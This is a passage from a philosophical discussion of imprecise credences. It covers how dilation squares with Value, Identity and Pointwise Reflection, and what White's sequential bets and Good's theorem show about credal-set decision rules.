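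Fischer's agent still has the same value sets as Joyce's as long as the agent forgets nothing, because conditionalizing a member on one piece of evidence and then on another gives the same result as conditionalizing it once on both. The view also requires rational belief to be proportioned to the evidence, which some philosophers reject. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that this requirement clashes with compelling norms for changing beliefs when an agent's evidence gets worse over time. If you saw the label and then forgot it, a view that counts only the evidence you still have would restore your credence of 1/2 in heads. That result is attractive, but the same policy would make you give up any well-founded opinion as soon as you lost the evidence for it.

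The question of deference remains without any passage of time. Even if the better-informed onlooker shares your prior set, her value set for heads differs from yours at the same moment, so you still need a reason not to adopt hers.

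## Versions of Reflection for credal sets, and the agent's choices

Whether you should adopt the onlooker's value set depends on what it means to defer to someone with imprecise credences. Eva and Stern point out that Reflection can be extended to credal sets in several ways, only some of which conflict with dilation. Three versions matter here, and they are equivalent for an agent with precise credences who is certain that she will conditionalize on the truth.

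### Three principles

White's argument relies on Value Reflection. If C(A) is your present value set for A and C+(A) is your later one, then for any set of numbers S,

C(A | C+(A) = S) = S.

That is, supposing that your later value set for A will be S, your present value set for A, given that supposition, should also be S. You violate this in the coin case, because your later value set for heads is [0, 1] but your present one is {1/2}.

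Identity Reflection concerns the whole credal set. If K is your present credal set and K+ is your later one, then for any set of probability functions X,

K(· | K+ = X) = X.

The dot stands for any proposition. If you conditionalize every member of your current credal set on the supposition that your later credal set will be X, the result should be X. In the coin case, you might end up with either of two credal sets, one for each label. Every member of the first is certain that "p" landed up, so supposing you will have that set amounts to supposing that "p" landed up. Conditionalizing on this gives you exactly that set, and the same goes for "not-p". You therefore satisfy Identity Reflection while your credence in heads is still 1/2.

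Sarah Moss proposed Pointwise Reflection in 2021. It replaces the equals sign in Value Reflection with the sign for a subset:

C(A | C+(A) = S) ⊆ S.

Conditional on your later value set for A being S, every member of your credal set should give A a probability within S. You satisfy this too, because 1/2 lies within [0, 1].

### What Identity Reflection requires

Topey and Miriam Schoenfield both mentioned Identity Reflection in 2012 and complained that people rarely know what their whole future credal set will be. Moss replies that the principle can constrain you even if you don't know. Suppose you will have one of two credal sets tomorrow and consider them equally likely. In one, the value set for rain runs from 0.1 to 0.2, and in the other it runs from 0.2 to 0.3. By Identity Reflection, each member's present probability for rain must be the average of a number from the first range and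 a number from the second, so it must be between 0.15 and 0.25.

The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for the coin. Both later ranges run from 0 to 1, so the average could be anywhere in that range. Identity Reflection permits a credence of 1/2 in heads but does not require it, and that credence comes from knowing that the coin is fair.

Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, proves that you satisfy Identity Reflection whenever you are certain that you will conditionalize your credal set on the true cell of a partition. This extends Briggs's result for precise credences. The proof assumes that every member of the set gives every possibility positive probability, and a member that gives p a probability of 0 violates this assumption. But the result still holds in the coin case, because every member gives each label a probability of 1/2.

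This gives you a reason not to adopt the onlooker's value set for heads. If she described her whole credal set, you would learn which label she saw, and you would adopt her credences. If she told you only that her value set for heads was [0, 1], you would learn nothing.

The weakness of this defence is that Identity Reflection is easy to satisfy. A full description of someone's credal set reveals the evidence she conditionalized on, so for an agent like you the principle requires little more than conditionalization. A critic who thinks the coin case is a reason not to conditionalize credal sets therefore has no reason to be persuaded. Molinari's theorem shows that dilation is compatible with one reasonable kind of deference to one's better-informed self, but not that rationality requires only that kind.

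### The gap in Pointwise Reflection

Moss objects that Identity Reflection is hard to use in practice because people seldom have opinions conditional on a complete description of a future credal set. Pointwise Reflection needs only the later value set for one proposition.

Moss argues that Pointwise Reflection follows from conditionalization for much the same reason as the original principle does. Given any cell that would make your later value set for A equal to S, each member of your credal set assigns A a probability in S. Given only that one of these cells is true, each member's probability for A is a weighted average of such probabilities. If S is an interval, that average must also be in S.

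But S might have gaps. In Molinari's version of the coin case, you know that the chance of p is either 0.4 or 0.6, and your credal set has two members, one for each chance. Your later value set for heads will be {0.4, 0.6} whichever label lands face up. Your present credence of 0.5 is not in that set, so you violate Pointwise Reflection even though you conditionalize perfectly.

Molinari prefers to repair the principle by applying it only to convex credal sets. A convex set that contains these two members also contains all their weighted averages, so the later value set is the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which includes 0.5. Conditionalizing a convex set always produces another convex set, so the repair works however much you learn. The alternative is to weaken the principle, so that your present values need only lie between the lowest and highest numbers in S. Molinari thinks this would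 make the principle less intuitively appealing, and notes that many theorists already use only convex sets.

However, requiring credal sets to be convex can prevent them from representing judgements of independence. Suppose you consider two propositions independent, and your credal set has one member that gives each of them probability 0.2 and another that gives each 0.8. The first gives their both being true 0.04 and the second gives it 0.64, so both members treat the propositions as independent. A convex set must also contain the equal average of the two, which gives each proposition 0.5 but gives both being true 0.34, rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. This doesn't happen in the coin case, because every member gives heads the same probability. But anyone who wants credal sets to represent judgements of independence has a good reason to prefer the weaker principle.

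Molinari also strengthens Pointwise Reflection to cover the expected values of gambles as well as the probabilities of propositions, because two credal sets can have the same value set for every proposition and still give different sets of expected values for a bet. This can happen with three possible outcomes and three probability functions.

| Function | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome | Expected value of the bet |
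|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The bet pays 1 on the first outcome, costs 1 on the second and pays nothing on the third. One credal set contains functions 1 and 2 with all their averages, and the other contains all three functions with all their averages. The two credal sets have the same value set for every proposition, but the bet's expected value is exactly 1/3 on every function in the first set and ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 across the second. This supports Joyce's general claim that value sets leave out something important about an agent's attitudes, although it does not show that anything is missing from your attitude to heads in particular.

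### Van Fraassen on vague opinion

The weaker repair resembles a principle that van Fraassen proposed fifteen years before White's argument. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) argues that your current opinion about an event must lie in the range spanned by the opinions you might later have. Van Fraassen calls this General Reflection and words it to cover people with vague opinions. In one example, a weather forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain in the evening, although on every possible course of events the forecaster's own procedures will lower the figure below 20 per cent by morning. Those procedures are clearly defective, but your credence in heads does not have this defect, since the opinions you might have after seeing the label span everything from 0 to 1.

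For precise agents, van Fraassen derives the original principle from the general one. Imagine a bet that has no effect unless your later credence in A is x, in which case you gain 1 − x if A is true and lose x if A is false. Whatever your later credence is, you will then expect to gain exactly 0 from this bet. By General Reflection you must expect 0 from it now, so P(A | P+(A) = x) = x. The derivation does not carry over to your dilated credence in heads. At any price for a bet on heads, different members of your credal set will give different expected gains, so your later expectation will not be a single number that you could be required to match now.

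*Updating Probability*, by van Fraassen and Halpern, states a similar requirement, that an agent's present probabilities should be a weighted average of the ones she might come to have. Each member of your credal set meets this requirement.

Van Fraassen (2006), in *Vague Expectation Value Loss*, objects to the standard way of updating credal sets because it lets apparently irrelevant news destroy expectations that an agent explicitly held before. He suggests that a stable vague opinion needs a more complex model than a set of probability functions. So an agent can satisfy van Fraassen's own General Reflection principle and still lose expectations in this way.

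### Weak and strong deference

General and Pointwise Reflection are easy to satisfy when the later opinion is very imprecise. If you know that someone's value set for a proposition is [0, 1], any credence you have in it lies within that set. Molinari therefore doubts that Pointwise Reflection captures everything we mean by deference.

In Molinari's example, Lucy reads only newspapers that favour the Democrats. If the polls strongly suggest a Democratic win, the papers report it and Lucy's credence in a win is 0.9. Otherwise they report nothing, and she has almost no opinion, with a value set of [0.01, 0.99]. Martha and Stewart would both adopt a credence of 0.9 if they learned that Lucy had it. If they learned that her value set was [0.01, 0.99], Martha would adopt it too, but Stewart would adopt a credence of exactly 1/2. Both satisfy Pointwise Reflection towards Lucy, but Martha seems to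 defer to her more fully.

Identity Reflection explains the difference. It requires you to make every judgement that all members of the other person's credal set share, and to make no others. Molinari proves that for convex credal sets whose members are certain which set they belong to, the strengthened version of Pointwise Reflection is equivalent to the first requirement alone. Stewart meets the first requirement but not the second.

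You are more like Martha than Stewart, because you would give up your credence of 1/2 if you learned the onlooker's whole credal set, whereas Stewart keeps his credence of 1/2 even after he learns Lucy's. You seem at first to treat the onlooker as Stewart treats Lucy because you have a credence of 1/2 where the onlooker has almost no opinion.

### White's two bets

White also argues that dilation leads to bad decisions. In the first of two bets, you win $2 if the coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails. Before you see the label, the expected gain is $0.50 under every member of your credal set. Suppose you accept the bet and may cancel it after seeing the label. If "p" lands up, a member that gives p a probability of 0.1 will also give heads 0.1, so the expected loss under that member is $0.70. If "not-p" lands up, the expected loss is the same under a member that gives p 0.9.

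What you do now depends on your decision rule. A cautious rule judges each option by its lowest expected value under any member of the credal set. With a value set of [0, 1] for heads, the lowest expected value of keeping the bet is −$1, so you cancel whichever label you see. You therefore give up a bet that was favorable under every member before you saw the label, and you could have predicted that you would.

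If cancelling costs $0.40, a cautious agent who considers only the choice in front of her will accept the bet and then pay to cancel it. She loses $0.40 for certain, although she could have avoided this by declining the bet.

The members' evaluations are clearer if we use them to compare complete plans beforehand. The table gives each plan's expected value in dollars.

| Plan for the first bet | Member with P(p) = 0.1 | Member with P(p) = 0.5 | Member with P(p) = 0.9 | Lowest value for any member |
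|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it whichever label lands up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cancel it whichever label lands up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it only after "p" | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| Keep it only after "not-p" | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

Always keeping the bet has a higher expected value than always cancelling it under every member of the credal set. It isn't the best plan under every member, since keeping the bet only after "not-p" does better under a member that gives p 0.1. But the cautious rule still selects always keeping the bet when you apply it to plans. So if you follow this rule, you plan in advance to keep the bet, then cancel it when you choose again after seeing the label.

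In the second bet, you win $1 if the coin landed heads and lose $2 if it landed tails, and you may take it after seeing the label. Before you see the label, the plan to take the bet whichever label appears has an expected loss of $0.50 according to every member. After you see "p", the bet has an expected gain of $0.25 according to a member that gives p 0.75. Under the cautious rule, you would still refuse. A more permissive rule, which Molinari takes from Isaac Levi, allows any option that has the highest expected value according to at least one member, so it allows you to take the bet.

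This rule allows you to take the bet after either label, although no single member supports taking it in both cases. After "p", the bet has a positive expected value only under members that give p more than 2/3, and after "not-p", only under members that give p less than 1/3. If you played this game with many coins and always took the second bet, you would lose an average of $0.50 each time, regardless of which propositions on the labels were true.

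You can avoid both problems by choosing a plan before the toss and then carrying it out. Under the cautious rule, you keep the first bet and refuse the second. Under the permissive rule, you can't plan to cancel the first bet under both labels or to take the second under both, because for every member of your credal set, some other plan is better.

A critic can fairly ask why you should stick to the plan once you have seen the label and your decision rule recommends something else. The best answer is that the plan already allowed for everything you would see. You knew in advance that you would see a label and how each credence function in your set would change in response, so seeing it gives you no new objection to the plan. Still, an agent with precise credences does not need this resolve. An agent with just one of the credence functions in your set would choose the best plan by those credences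 and still want to carry it out after seeing the label. So White's bets do reveal a disadvantage of imprecise credences, at least for an agent who chooses afresh at each step.

### Paying not to know

The same conflict affects the value of evidence. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) states I. J. Good's theorem that an agent with precise credences should never pay to avoid free evidence before a decision. The theorem holds for each member of your credal set. In the first bet, under a member that assigns p 0.1, your expected value is $0.85 if you can see the label before deciding and $0.50 if you can't. Under a member that assigns p 0.5, it is $0.50 either way.

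A cautious agent without a binding plan, however, can foresee that she will cancel the first bet if she sees the label, so seeing it is worth $0 to her. If she doesn't look, she will keep the bet, which has an expected gain of $0.50 under every probability function in her credal set. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.50 not to see the label, although an agent with any one of those functions as her only credence function would pay nothing.

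Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for imprecise agents under the plausible existing decision theories. They add that much depends on how such agents should make sequences of choices. They prefer theories that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require her to avoid it. The two rules above differ in this way. The cautious rule requires an agent who foresees her own choices not to look at the label. Under the permissive rule, she might keep or cancel the bet after looking, so she is allowed either to look or not to. If she can commit to keeping the bet, looking does no harm under either rule.

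Molinari connects these choices with deference by asking when you should let someone else choose for you. Suppose you are both precise agents and she is certain what her own credences are. Then you expect her to choose at least as well as you would in every decision exactly when you satisfy Reflection towards her whole probability function. For imprecise agents, "at least as well" has several meanings, because her credal set may permit several options. On a weak reading, it is enough that, for each member of your credal set and each option you could choose, there is some pattern of choices permitted by her set that the member expects to do at least as well.

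Under the permissive rule, your dilated self passes this test for the first bet, because she is permitted to keep it under both labels. But she is also permitted to cancel it under both, which has a lower expected value, according to every member of your credal set, than your keeping it now. Before you leave the decision to her, you need to know which permitted choices she will make, and you can't work that out from her credal set.
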